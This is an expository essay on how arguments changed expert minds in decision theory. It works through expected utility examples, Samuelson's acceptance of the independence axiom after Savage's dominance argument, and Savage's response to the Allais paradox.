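# Which kinds of arguments have changed expert minds in decision theory

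## How to tell that an argument changed an expert's mind

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they do not know what their choices will lead to. It began around 1650, when Blaise Pascal, Pierre de Fermat and Christiaan Huygens worked out fair prices for games of chance, and it is now part of economics, statistics and philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the normative branch of decision theory concerns the criteria a person's preferences should satisfy in any situation, not which values the person should have. The orthodox account of these criteria is expected utility theory. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to that theory, lists four standing challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion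 to risk.

Specialists have disagreed about expected utility since the 1940s. Philosophers seldom change their views, but some decision theorists have done so in print or in letters that survive. Decision theorists assess reasons for choosing, so one might expect good arguments to change their minds, but showing that an argument did so is harder than it sounds.

### Acts, states and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, part of *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Her two options, or acts, are to take the umbrella or leave it. Two states of the world are outside her control, rain and no rain. An act and a state together determine an outcome, and a utility is a number that measures how much she prefers that outcome to the others. Suppose being dry but encumbered has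 utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10, and the probability of rain is 0.6.

An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities were 4 instead of 5, 2 instead of 0 and 8 instead of 10, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The decision therefore depends on the gaps between the utilities as well as their order, and critics of the theory have often asked what those gaps could mean.

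Sometimes no arithmetic seems necessary. Dominance is the principle that you should choose an option that does at least as well as another in every possible state and better in some, provided the states do not depend on the choice. The proviso is easy to forget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that if he is going to pass an exam, studying wastes effort, and that if he is going to fail, studying wastes effort too, so he had better not study. Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, puts utilities to the same mistake:

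| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

For Schwarz's student, the payoff from not studying is 4 higher than from studying if she passes and 6 higher if she fails. If her chance of passing were the same either way, not studying would be better, whatever that chance was. But she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. The expected utility of studying is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

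The meaning of "depend" in the proviso is disputed. Schwarz distinguishes three senses of independence. An act and a state are logically independent if every combination of the two is possible, probabilistically independent if neither is evidence about the other, and causally independent if neither influences the other. Studying and passing are independent only in the logical sense, which is why nobody defends the student. Experts disagree about cases where an act is evidence of a state it doesn't influence. The famous example is Newcomb's problem, where you can take either a closed box or that box plus $1,000. A reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted you would take that box alone. Those who require causal independence can use dominance here, so they take the box and the $1,000, but those who require probabilistic independence can't use it.

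### What people do and what they ought to do

Expected utility theory has been used both to describe how people choose and to prescribe how they should. Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, illustrates the difference with a lottery ticket that costs five euros and has one chance in 10,000 of winning a holiday in Greece. If the holiday has a utility of 60,000 and losing the five euros has a utility of −7, buying the ticket has an expected utility of about −1. If not buying has a utility of zero, the person should not buy the ticket. Someone could agree with every step of this reasoning and still buy it. The purchase would count against the theory as a description of how people choose, but not as advice on how to choose.

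An economist can conclude that people do not maximize expected utility without changing their mind about whether people should. From the 1970s on, experimental evidence against expected utility theory accumulated, and decision theorists built other models of behavior, including prospect theory. According to Moscati, philosophers paid those models little attention, chiefly because they did not regard them as valid guides to what one ought to do. Still, the questions of how people choose and how they should choose have never been completely separate. The earliest theorists checked their recommended prices against the conduct of merchants and practiced gamblers, because they thought that if competent people refuse a bet, a rule in favor of accepting it may be wrong.

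### The arguments to watch for

Seven kinds of argument recur. The simplest is the appeal to an axiom, a general condition on preferences that the listener should find obvious. The standard example is transitivity, the condition that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Another is the sure-thing principle, which many people find much less obvious. Under this principle, the choice between two options should not depend on states of the world in which both give the same result.

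A theorem can persuade people of a conclusion they resist by deriving it from axioms they accept. In *What are axiomatizations good for?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) imagine listeners who find it weird, or worse, to put numbers on human values and emotions and then maximize them. The same listeners readily accept transitivity and completeness, the condition that a person can compare any two options. A proof that these two conditions are equivalent to maximizing a utility function shows them that the idea they found weird follows from what they already accept. Gilboa and colleagues call such theorems "rhetorical devices" as praise, meaning tools of reasoning that truly convince a person and that she might use in her next debate. They also point out that the theorem doesn't change the content of the theory. A listener who still rejects the conclusion may therefore decide to reject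 an axiom she had accepted.

Another way to argue for an axiom is to show that anyone who violates it could be led into a sure loss. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each exchange and end up with the option she started with and less money. This argument appeals to her dislike of losing, which may be firmer than her sense of what is obvious.

A troubling example, by contrast, is a single case in which a theory gives advice that nobody would follow. The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli found one against a principle he had himself defended, that the fair price of a gamble is its average payoff. Gabriel Cramer, another Swiss mathematician, later simplified it to a game in which a coin is tossed until it lands tails. The player receives one écu if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. The average payoff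 is 1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 4 × ⅛ + …, an endless sum of halves, so the principle implies that the player should pay any price to play. Both men thought that no sensible person would do so.

There are three other kinds of argument. One is that people who follow a theory do better. The long-run arguments for expected utility are of this kind, and so is the complaint that people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem end up poorer. Another explains why an intuition misleads. For example, the student's reasoning is seductive because a table of outcomes doesn't show how studying affects the chance of passing. The third is about which procedure a person would adopt in advance. Someone who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor might try to become disposed to take one box. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defender of taking both boxes may grant that this preparation is rational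 and still call taking one box irrational, so it is not obvious what the question about procedures could settle.

### What a changed mind leaves behind

The best evidence is a published retraction, such as that of Leonard J. Savage, the American statistician who gave expected utility its most influential set of axioms for uncertain events. In the 1954 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, he promised to use personal degrees of belief to justify the popular statistical methods of the day, whose supporters understood probability as long-run frequency. He later told an audience of statisticians, in *Subjective Probability and Statistical Practice*, that his attitude to the subjectivist movement had "changed materially" since the book. In the new preface to the second edition (Savage, 1972), he called his earlier promise a "rash and unfulfilled promise" and named methods he had lost faith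 in, including almost all of the usual significance tests.

Savage clearly changed his mind, but it is less clear why. By his own account, he had already admitted in the second half of the 1954 book that he had not found a justification for one method after another, and he joked that only Freud could explain how his promise to justify them survived so many revisions of the manuscript. He had therefore acknowledged the failure years before he drew the conclusion from it. A retraction shows what someone came to reject and roughly when, but the reasons in it are recalled afterward and shaped by hindsight.

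Letters are often written closer to the time an expert's thinking shifts, and they can show shifts that were never published. In *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, Zappia read Savage's private exchanges with his critics and found that he took their proposed generalizations seriously, although he never really engaged with them in his publications. He was willing to consider a more realistic set of axioms carefully if the critics could supply one. This openness falls short of a change of mind, and some of it may be courtesy to a correspondent.

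Repeated surveys include experts who never retract a view in print or reveal a change of mind in a letter. The PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers the same questions in 2009 and 2020, and among those who answered both times, the balance of opinion on Newcomb's problem hardly changed. But the balance can stay the same while individuals switch in both directions, and the samples of specialists are tiny. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports answers to the Newcomb question from 48 decision theorists, 73% for two boxes and 21% for one, so each person accounts for about two percentage points.

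A revised theory is another kind of evidence, because the revision often addresses the specific objection. Nicolaus Bernoulli defended the average-payoff principle in a dissertation of 1709. In a letter of September 1713 he described the first version of his game, played with a die (both dates are from Moscati's history). In further letters he proposed that people treat very improbable events as impossible, which removes the large, remote prizes that caused the problem. Few later cases are as clear as this one, where the earlier view, the argument and the revision are all on record and the argument was his own. In a strong case, the person usually names the argument, does so soon after meeting it, and changes the part of the view that it attacked.

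### What can pass for persuasion

A field can change its opinion without anyone in it being persuaded. In the 2020 survey, 73% of decision theorists favored two boxes, compared with 39% of philosophers at large. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or students who find dominance compelling may be more likely to go into decision theory, while those who find it perverse specialize in something else. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it records specialists' views at only one time. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, a summary of polls that Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected, reports that groups other than philosophers split about evenly or lean towards one box, which is consistent with either explanation.

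The prevailing view in a field can also change because one generation replaces another. By Moscati's account, most economists accepted expected utility, with reservations, between the 1870s and the 1910s, few accepted it by the early 1940s, and within a couple of decades it was the dominant model again. These shifts could have happened without any economist changing their mind, if younger economists disagreed with older ones. The PhilPapers survey has an example from another part of philosophy, the question of whether there is a priori knowledge, which is knowledge that does not rest on experience. Between 2009 and 2020, respondents who took part only once moved the departments' figures towards yes, while those who answered both times moved towards no.

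Citations and textbook chapters are poor evidence that a theory has convinced experts, because they may use it for its tractable mathematics. Expected utility remains the primary model in finance, game theory and several other areas of economics, and Moscati gives two reasons: no rival has won comparable agreement, and the theory is simple and adaptable. An economist may use it daily without holding any view on how people ought to choose. Gilboa and colleagues raise a related worry that axiomatic work, their own specialty, may attract some of the best minds to problems that are difficult but of little importance. Savage's book had its great success in economics while he was giving up on what he had promised the statisticians.

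### Verdicts, theories and questions

Even a real change of mind may be smaller than it looks. An expert can change a verdict, which is a judgment about what to do in a particular case, without changing the theory, which is a general account that yields such verdicts. An expert can also change the theory and keep the verdict. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject the causal version of dominance, the crucial premise of the standard argument for taking both boxes, but defend taking both boxes on other grounds. Bernoulli and Cramer agreed that no sensible person would pay without limit for the coin game, but they drew different theories from that verdict. Bernoulli discounted small probabilities, while Cramer proposed that extra money is worth less the more one has. On Cramer's proposal, a precursor of utility, the game is worth a little under three écus if the value of a sum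 is its square root.

It is harder to tell when an expert has changed their mind about which question is worth asking, because their old and new writings may not contradict each other. In 1954, Savage wanted to know how personal probability could justify the accepted statistical methods. By 1971, when he wrote the new preface, he was asking which methods would still be acceptable under personal probability.

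Whether such a change is an improvement by the person's own standards is a separate question. The answer is easy for the exam student, because once she notices that studying raises her chance of passing, studying is better by her own utilities and aims. Savage's discovery of the likelihood principle, roughly that data bear on hypotheses only through how probable each hypothesis makes them, looks similar. He was unaware of the principle when he wrote the first edition, but it follows from Bayes' theorem, which he already accepted. Nicolaus Bernoulli's case is harder. By the rule he defended in 1709, declining the coin game at a price of a million écus is a mistake, so adopting a rule that permits the refusal is a change for the worse, but by the rule he proposed later, it is a change for the better. When a change is better by the new rule but worse by the old one, it is unclear what would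 make it an improvement, or by whose standard.

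## How Samuelson came to accept expected utility, 1950 to 1952

Paul Samuelson, an economist at MIT, wrote three papers against the new axiomatic form of expected utility theory between mid-April and early May 1950. Two years later he was defending it in public. Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, traces the change through letters from May to September 1950 between Samuelson and three supporters of the theory: Savage and Milton Friedman, both at the University of Chicago, and Jacob Marschak of the Cowles Commission, a research group in mathematical economics.

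### The theorem and its axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published their axioms in an appendix to the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Their theory is about choices between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a known probability for each. Friedman and Savage published a simpler version of the axioms in 1952, which Mongin (2019) gives in *The Allais paradox*.

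The first axiom is that a person can compare any two lotteries and that her comparisons are transitive. The second is continuity. Roughly, if she ranks A above B and B above C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. The third is the independence axiom. For any lotteries p, q and r, and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1,

p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

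Here ≽ means "is at least as good as", and αp + (1 − α)r is the lottery that gives p with probability α and r otherwise. In words, mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, should not change which one you prefer.

According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility u(x) for each outcome x such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ pᵢu(xᵢ). Once a zero and a unit are chosen for the scale, her preferences determine all the other utilities.

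An example shows where the utilities come from. Suppose a woman prefers Paris to London, and London to staying at home. We give Paris a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. By continuity, some chance of Paris, with home as the alternative, is as good to her as a certain trip to London. If that chance is 70%, London has a utility of 0.7. Now suppose she has a lottery with a 20% chance of Paris, a 50% chance of London and a 30% chance of home. By independence, we can replace London with the equivalent 70% chance of Paris. Her total chance of Paris is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, which is also the lottery's expected utility. Any lottery over the three outcomes reduces in this way to a single chance of Paris, and she prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

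This proof relies mainly on independence, yet the 1947 appendix did not list it. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, found that a few theorists recognized its importance in the late 1940s and that it first appeared in print in 1950, in papers by Marschak and by John Nash. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud showed in 1952 that the original axioms implied it. Samuelson called his own version strong independence. Selden (2013), in *Univariate Versus Bivariate Strong Independence*, traces it to Samuelson's work of 1950, when he was attacking the theory.

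### The objection from complementary goods

Samuelson already knew a similar condition, called separability, from the theory of consumption. Under separability, the rate at which a consumer would exchange one good for another does not depend on how much she has of anything else, so her utility is a sum with one term for each good. In *Elucidation that Samuelson (1940) was the first to write an independence/separability type condition*, Wakker credits Samuelson with stating it first because it was already in his 1940 Harvard thesis.

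Separability is convenient but does not hold for ordinary consumption. A woman who prefers a trip to Paris over one to London may rationally prefer London if she already has vouchers for London theatres, because the vouchers and the London trip are complements, meaning that each is worth more with the other.

The independence axiom looks like separability applied to lotteries. Under this axiom, a third lottery cannot affect the ranking of the first two, and utility is a sum with one term for each outcome. But if a third good can affect the ranking of two others, a third lottery might too. According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a blog post that summarizes Moscati's article, Samuelson thought of expected utility as a simple approximation, like separability. Such an approximation can be useful to economists, but a person whose preferences depart from it has not made a mistake.

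### Insurance and lottery tickets

Friedman and Savage had defended the theory in 1948 by using it to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Suppose a homeowner has one chance in 1,000 of losing €200,000. Her average loss is €200, but she pays €300 for insurance. She also pays €5 for one chance in a million of winning €2 million, although the average prize is only €2. If she maximizes expected utility, the insurance makes sense only if each extra euro is worth less to her than the one before, and the ticket only if each extra euro is worth more. Friedman and Savage concluded that the utility of money must rise more and more slowly over one range of wealth and then faster and faster over a higher range.

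Samuelson answered that "there's as much to be learned about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal" (quoted in *Samuelson & Expected Utility*). Dostoyevsky's gamblers play out of excitement and compulsion, which a curve for the utility of money leaves out. The argument is also logically weak, because Friedman and Savage chose the shape of their curve to fit the two habits. The fit shows only that the habits are compatible with expected utility, and they are compatible with other theories too. The economist Mark Machina later showed, in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (1982), that a model without independence can account for the same observations, as long as preferences vary smoothly with the probabilities.

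In his objection about complements, Samuelson doubted that a reasonable person had to obey the independence axiom. Data on what people buy could not have answered this objection, even if expected utility had fit the data perfectly.

### What a sane person would prefer

Savage found a better argument in a 1950 letter. He compared two actions, I and II, where the consequence of I is not preferred to that of II in any possible event, and the consequence of II is preferred in at least one. Savage wrote that "any sane preferer would prefer II to I." According to the blog post, this sentence finally persuaded Samuelson.

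The sentence is a version of dominance, and it does not mention mixtures or independence. A coin toss connects them:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Action I | Trip to London | Theatre vouchers |
| Action II | Trip to Paris | Theatre vouchers |

The woman prefers Paris to London, so action II gives her the outcome she prefers if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the two actions give her the same thing. By Savage's principle, she should prefer action II. Independence requires the same preference when α is one half, p is Paris, q is London and r is the vouchers.

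The argument works with any other prize in place of the vouchers, and with any probability α of heads above zero. The prize for heads can also be a ticket in a further lottery, p or q. If she prefers p to q, she should prefer αp + (1 − α)r to αq + (1 − α)r. To cover indifference, we need a small addition, that two actions are equally good if their consequences are equally good in every event. Samuelson's own version of the argument covers that case.

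The coin toss also shows why the comparison to consumer goods is wrong. Vouchers make London more attractive to someone who will have both, but in the coin toss the woman gets the vouchers instead of the trip. HET Website's *The Early Debates*, a history of the theory's reception, gives the same reply with travel agencies in place of a coin. Selden writes that Samuelson had blown "hot and cold" on the axiom but ended up defending it with the same argument, that if one side of the coin comes up, the other cannot.

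### Whether the argument is neutral

The fact that only one outcome occurs doesn't show that the others are irrelevant to it. The HET Website has an example in which a free film set in Paris replaces the vouchers. Someone who has just missed a trip to Paris might spend the film cursing her luck, but she might enjoy it if she had just missed a trip to London. She could then reasonably choose the action that offers a chance of London, even though she would rather go to Paris.

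A defender of independence can reply that these are two different outcomes, a film with disappointment and a film without it. The actions then differ when the coin lands tails, so Savage's principle does not apply and her choice does not violate the axiom. The reply is fair in this case, but if defenders can redescribe the outcomes whenever a choice looks like a violation, no choice will ever count as one. Savage's argument therefore needs a limit on what can count as part of a consequence, and the sentence in his letter does not give one.

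The step from trips to lottery tickets involves another assumption. A man might value lotteries over three prizes, €0, €60 and €100, as follows. He squares his chance of winning at least €60 and multiplies the result by 60. He then squares his chance of winning €100, multiplies that by 40, the difference between the two prizes, and adds the two figures. He always prefers a better chance of a bigger prize, so he respects dominance among the prizes. He values €60 for certain at 60 and a 70% chance of €100 at 0.49 × 60 + 0.49 × 40 = 49, so he prefers the €60.

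Now he faces a fair coin toss. On tails he gets €100 whatever he chooses. On heads he gets either the €60 or the ticket with a 70% chance of €100, and he must choose between them before the toss. With the €60, the gamble is worth 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 to him. With the ticket, he has an 85% chance of €100, which is worth 0.7225 × 100 = 72.25 to him, so he chooses the ticket and violates independence.

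He violates Savage's principle if the consequence of heads is the ticket itself, because he prefers €60 to the ticket. He does not violate it if the consequences are the sums he ends up with, because after heads the ticket leaves him better off than the €60 if it wins and worse off if it loses. To derive independence from the principle, we have to treat a lottery that has not yet been drawn as a consequence, and assume that he should rank it, both before and after the toss, as he would on its own.

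The French economist Maurice Allais raised this point against Samuelson at a conference in Paris in May 1952, where he was the leading critic of expected utility. According to Mongin, Allais objected that Samuelson was inferring a person's preferences before the first uncertainty was resolved from the preferences they would have afterwards. Someone choosing beforehand can take into account how r combines with p or with q. Samuelson published the argument again later that year, in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952), without mentioning the objection.

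Mongin adds a criticism of his own, that Samuelson picked a convenient way of attaching prizes to events. Suppose that a card drawn from a shuffled pack decides the prize, and that the woman likes the vouchers less than either trip:

| | Hearts | Diamonds | Clubs | Spades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action I | London | London | Vouchers | Vouchers |
| Action II | Paris | Vouchers | Paris | Vouchers |

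The chances are the same as with the coin, but now action I is better if the card is a diamond, so neither action dominates the other. To carry over the verdict from the coin, she has to accept that only the probabilities of the prizes matter, not which events yield them. She also needs transitivity to link the four gambles. *Reconsiderations in the Foundations of Decision under Uncertainty* (1987) similarly suggests that the dispute between Allais and Savage over independence can be recast as one about transitivity and the principle that only probabilities matter. This criticism has less force against Samuelson than Allais's criticism does, because von Neumann and Morgenstern defined lotteries by their probabilities, so anyone who works within their framework has already accepted that principle.

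The dominance argument is therefore not neutral, though it starts close to what Samuelson already believed. Mongin, drawing on Moscati's evidence, reports that Samuelson's view of lotteries before 1950 was close to a short list of conditions that Allais would later accept: a consistent ordering, the use of objective probabilities where they exist, and dominance among prizes. These conditions are weaker than independence, as the man with the unusual rule shows. Friedman and Savage had confused dominance with independence in 1948, but Samuelson never did, so he is unlikely to have accepted independence by mistaking it for dominance. He probably came to think that the reason for dominance among prizes, that one should look at what happens in each event, also applied to lotteries.

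### What the correspondents believed by 1952

At the Paris conference, Samuelson maintained that the axioms followed from the notion of rationality under risk. His opinion of the theory as an explanation of what real people do had not improved. He called it "rather insignificant" in that role and said he would defend only "its normative interest". He had changed his mind only about how people ought to choose, which the argument from insurance and gambling had not addressed.

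Savage also changed his reasons for accepting expected utility. In 1948 he and Friedman had supported it as a hypothesis about behavior. At the Paris conference he presented his axioms, which were part of his work on a theorem for events without given probabilities, as principles that nobody would want to violate deliberately. He claimed only that they sometimes agreed with what people do. Mongin points out that Savage had largely reached this position by the time of the conference, though some historians have thought he retreated to it after Allais confronted him with choices that violated the theory. Moscati connects the change to the letters of 1950. Having to answer someone who would not accept evidence about gamblers may have shown Savage which of his reasons he was relying on.

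Friedman and Marschak seem to have changed their views less. Friedman was the only participant in Paris who made a sustained attempt to discuss the theory as an empirical generalization. Marschak had already identified the axioms with rational behavior in his 1950 paper.

There is strong evidence that an argument changed Samuelson's mind. His attack, the letters and his public defense all fall within about two years, and in the defense he answers the objection he had once pressed. It is less certain that one sentence persuaded him, because he had been arguing with three capable opponents for months, and Moscati describes a "joint intellectual journey". But Samuelson's own case for the axiom in 1952 uses the reasoning in Savage's letter and none of the arguments he had dismissed.

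The change also lasted. In his 1963 paper *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson criticized people who refuse a single favorable bet but accept a long series of them. Suppose someone would refuse the bet at any level of wealth the series could bring. She would then refuse the last bet whatever had happened before it. That leaves the second-to-last bet as the final one she might accept, so she would refuse it too, and so on back to the first. Like the coin argument, this one depends on what the person would want in each event taken separately.

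### Baumol and the measurement of utility

William Baumol, another American economist, also wrote to Samuelson in 1950 and criticized the theory, but his best-known complaint was about measurement. Most economists then held that utility could only rank options, and that the size of the gaps between utilities had no meaning. The gaps matter in expected utility, so the theory seemed to revive an idea that economists had abandoned. According to the HET Website, Samuelson made this complaint in 1950 and Baumol in 1951.

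The gaps between the utilities of outcomes matter because they describe which lotteries a person would choose, and they need not measure how strongly she feels. In the earlier example, London had a utility of 0.7, and a 60% chance of Paris had an expected utility of 0.6. If we square both totals, we get 0.49 and 0.36, and London still comes first. But if we square the utility of London before working out the totals, London has 0.49 and the chance of Paris still has 0.6, so the chance of Paris comes first. The totals for whole lotteries only rank them, as the older economists wanted.

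By 1958 Baumol was writing of a "cardinal utility which is ordinal". Economists call a utility cardinal if the gaps between its values matter, and ordinal if it only ranks options. By using the phrase Baumol accepted this answer, so he had apparently dropped his complaint about measurement. His reason was a clearer account of what the numbers meant, which someone could accept while still rejecting independence. It shows no sign of Savage's argument about what a sane person would prefer.

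## Allais's lotteries and Savage's change of choice

In 1950, Savage helped persuade Samuelson that an axiom followed from something Samuelson already believed. Two years later, Allais gave Savage an example in which Savage's choices violated his own axioms. Savage kept the axioms and changed one of the choices, but Allais never withdrew his objection.

### The four gambles

Allais's prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, which Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, puts at roughly $285,000 and $1.4 million in 1952 dollars. Savage used larger sums in his book. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reproduce his version:

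| | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

A person chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, and separately between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage expected many readers to choose Gamble 1, because they would not think a chance of a very large fortune made up for even a small risk of losing a large one. He expected many of the same readers to choose Gamble 4, because its prize is much larger than Gamble 3's and the chances of winning are nearly equal.

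Nobody who maximizes expected utility can make both choices. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1, and $2,500,000 a utility of v. She prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 only if

1 > 0.10v + 0.89, which means v < 1.1.

She prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 only if

0.10v > 0.11, which means v > 1.1.

A cautious person with v = 1.05 takes Gambles 1 and 3, and a bolder one with v = 2 takes Gambles 2 and 4. No value of v leads to Gambles 1 and 4, so we can't explain that pair by saying that extra money matters less to the rich.

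The independence axiom rules the pair out. Gambles 1 and 2 share an 89% chance of $500,000. If we replace it in both with an 89% chance of nothing, we get Gambles 3 and 4, and the axiom does not allow this replacement to change anyone's preference.

### A lunch break in Paris

During a lunch break at the Paris conference of 12 to 17 May 1952, Allais asked Savage to make two hypothetical choices of this kind. Savage immediately preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which violated his own theory.

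The published proceedings do not mention the exchange. According to Mongin, they contain none of Allais's famous examples, which Allais wrote up that summer and published in 1953. Savage's book is the main evidence for what he chose and why he changed his mind.

The proceedings do record a similar example from another French participant, Morlat. One option gives a 1% chance of the guillotine, a 49% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of 2,000 francs. The alternative raises the chance of the guillotine to 2%, lowers the chance of 1,000 francs to 48%, and replaces the 2,000 francs with a million. Many people refuse the extra risk. Morlat then raised the chance of the guillotine to 49% in the first option and 50% in the second, and kept the rest of the trade the same. Many of the same people now accept the extra risk, because 49% and 50% seem so close. Expected utility requires the same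 answer both times, since each choice adds one percentage point to the chance of death in return for the same improvement in the prize. Morlat did not think it unreasonable to answer differently.

Savage and Allais went on arguing by letter, but neither persuaded the other. Heukelom's notes list a letter from Allais dated 19 May, two days after the conference closed, and a long reply from Savage in March 1953 that more or less ended the discussion. Between those letters, Savage sent Allais a sketch of his own utility curve for money.

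### One hundred tickets

Savage's theory covers events that have no given probabilities, so it uses the sure-thing principle in place of the independence axiom. He illustrates the principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. Savage concludes that he should buy without waiting for the result.

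The formal axiom concerns four acts, f, g, f′ and g′, and an event E. Outside E, f and g give the same results, and so do f′ and g′. Inside E, f and f′ give the same results, and so do g and g′. Under the axiom, anyone who prefers f to g should also prefer f′ to g′.

To apply this to Allais's gambles, Savage imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
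|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

The chances are the same as before. In his 1954 book Savage reasoned as follows:

1. If the winning ticket is one of 12 to 100, it makes no difference which gamble he picked, in either choice.
2. He can therefore think only about tickets 1 to 11, where the two choices are exactly alike.
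3. Both choices then depend on whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000.
4. He would rather keep the $500,000.
5. He therefore prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and, contrary to his first reaction, Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

Savage thought the third step had a claim to objectivity but called the fourth a matter of "purely personal taste". A bolder person could accept the first three steps, take the ten chances in eleven, and end up with Gambles 2 and 4. The argument rules out Allais's combination but does not show which of the two choices to change.

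### Whether Savage corrected an error

Savage reversed his preference between Gambles 3 and 4 and wrote of the change, "I have corrected an error." He admitted that preferences are subjective and so cannot be wrong in the ordinary sense, but he used a story to explain how they can be wrong in another. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems small to him. Then he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio, and he decides that he was about to make a mistake.

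Dietrich and colleagues looked for the mistake in each case. Savage had changed which outcomes he was comparing, but he had not misread the percentages, miscalculated, or given in to an impulse against his better judgment. With the percentages, he compares a 90% chance of nothing with an 89% chance, which seem almost the same. With the tickets, he focuses on ticket 1, where one gamble pays $500,000 and the other pays nothing. The car buyer similarly first compares two large totals and then compares $93.85 with zero. Savage does not explain why the later comparison is the right one in either case. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that he endorsed his new preference because he approved of the format in which he had formed it, which was the format of his own theory.

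They also asked whether the argument assumes what it should prove. They start from the philosopher John Broome's complaint that many writers describe what rationality requires without explaining how anyone could reason their way to it. They find that Savage avoids this complaint because he reasons about the gambles themselves, not from the belief that his axiom is correct. If one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, he would rather have Gamble 3 than Gamble 4. If any other ticket comes up, the two gambles are equally good. Since one of tickets 1 to 11 might come up, he would rather have Gamble 3.

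This inference seemed right to Savage before he applied it here, so he was not arguing in a circle. But the argument would not persuade Allais, who denied that someone may always reason this way. To him, it just restated the principle in dispute.

Savage's argument gave him a preference for Gamble 3, but no step in it removed the preference he already had for Gamble 4. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that the old preference faded when he saw the two side by side. In the same book, Savage wrote that whenever he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt uncomfortable and found that at least one of these was no longer a preference. Yet he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his original choices among Allais's gambles. Someone else might go through the same steps, feel the same conflict and lose the new preference instead.

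Like Samuelson, Savage had assigned prizes to events in a way that suited his argument, as the Norwegian economist Ole Hagen pointed out in 1972. If Gamble 4 pays on tickets 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11, all the probabilities stay the same, but the two choices no longer look alike. Mongin considers Savage's argument specious for this reason, and Allais adopted the criticism in 1979. But Allais had stated his own example in probabilities alone, so he could not easily argue that it matters which tickets pay. If it doesn't matter, the disagreement is again about whether tickets 12 to 100 can affect the choice.

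Savage's account gives his reasoning in full and dates from within two years of the conference, so it is good evidence that he changed his choice. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning would have moved someone with less at stake, because the sure-thing principle was central to the theory he was about to publish, and changing a hypothetical choice had no practical consequences for him. He did write that anyone who tentatively accepts a theory of how to choose must study the cases where it seems to lead them astray and decide each one by reflection.

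### What Allais meant to show

Mongin argues that Allais was writing about how a rational person may behave, although many economists now read his example as evidence about how people do behave. The record of the conference supports Mongin, since Allais told the participants that the question was whether a rational man should follow expected utility, and that "the problem lies here and nowhere else". Heukelom instead reads Allais as treating every axiom as an empirical claim that observations could refute. The two readings may be closer than they look, because Allais thought that one could learn what rationality is by observing rational people.

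Allais argued in four steps in his 1953 article. First, expected utility does not describe how real people choose, which everyone accepted by then. Second, whether it describes how rational people choose is a separate question, which a list of axioms cannot settle, because someone can ask whether a rational person must obey the axioms. Third, rationality in the abstract requires only his short list of conditions, which do not imply expected utility. Fourth, when we observe the choices of people we consider rational, some choose Gambles 1 and 4.

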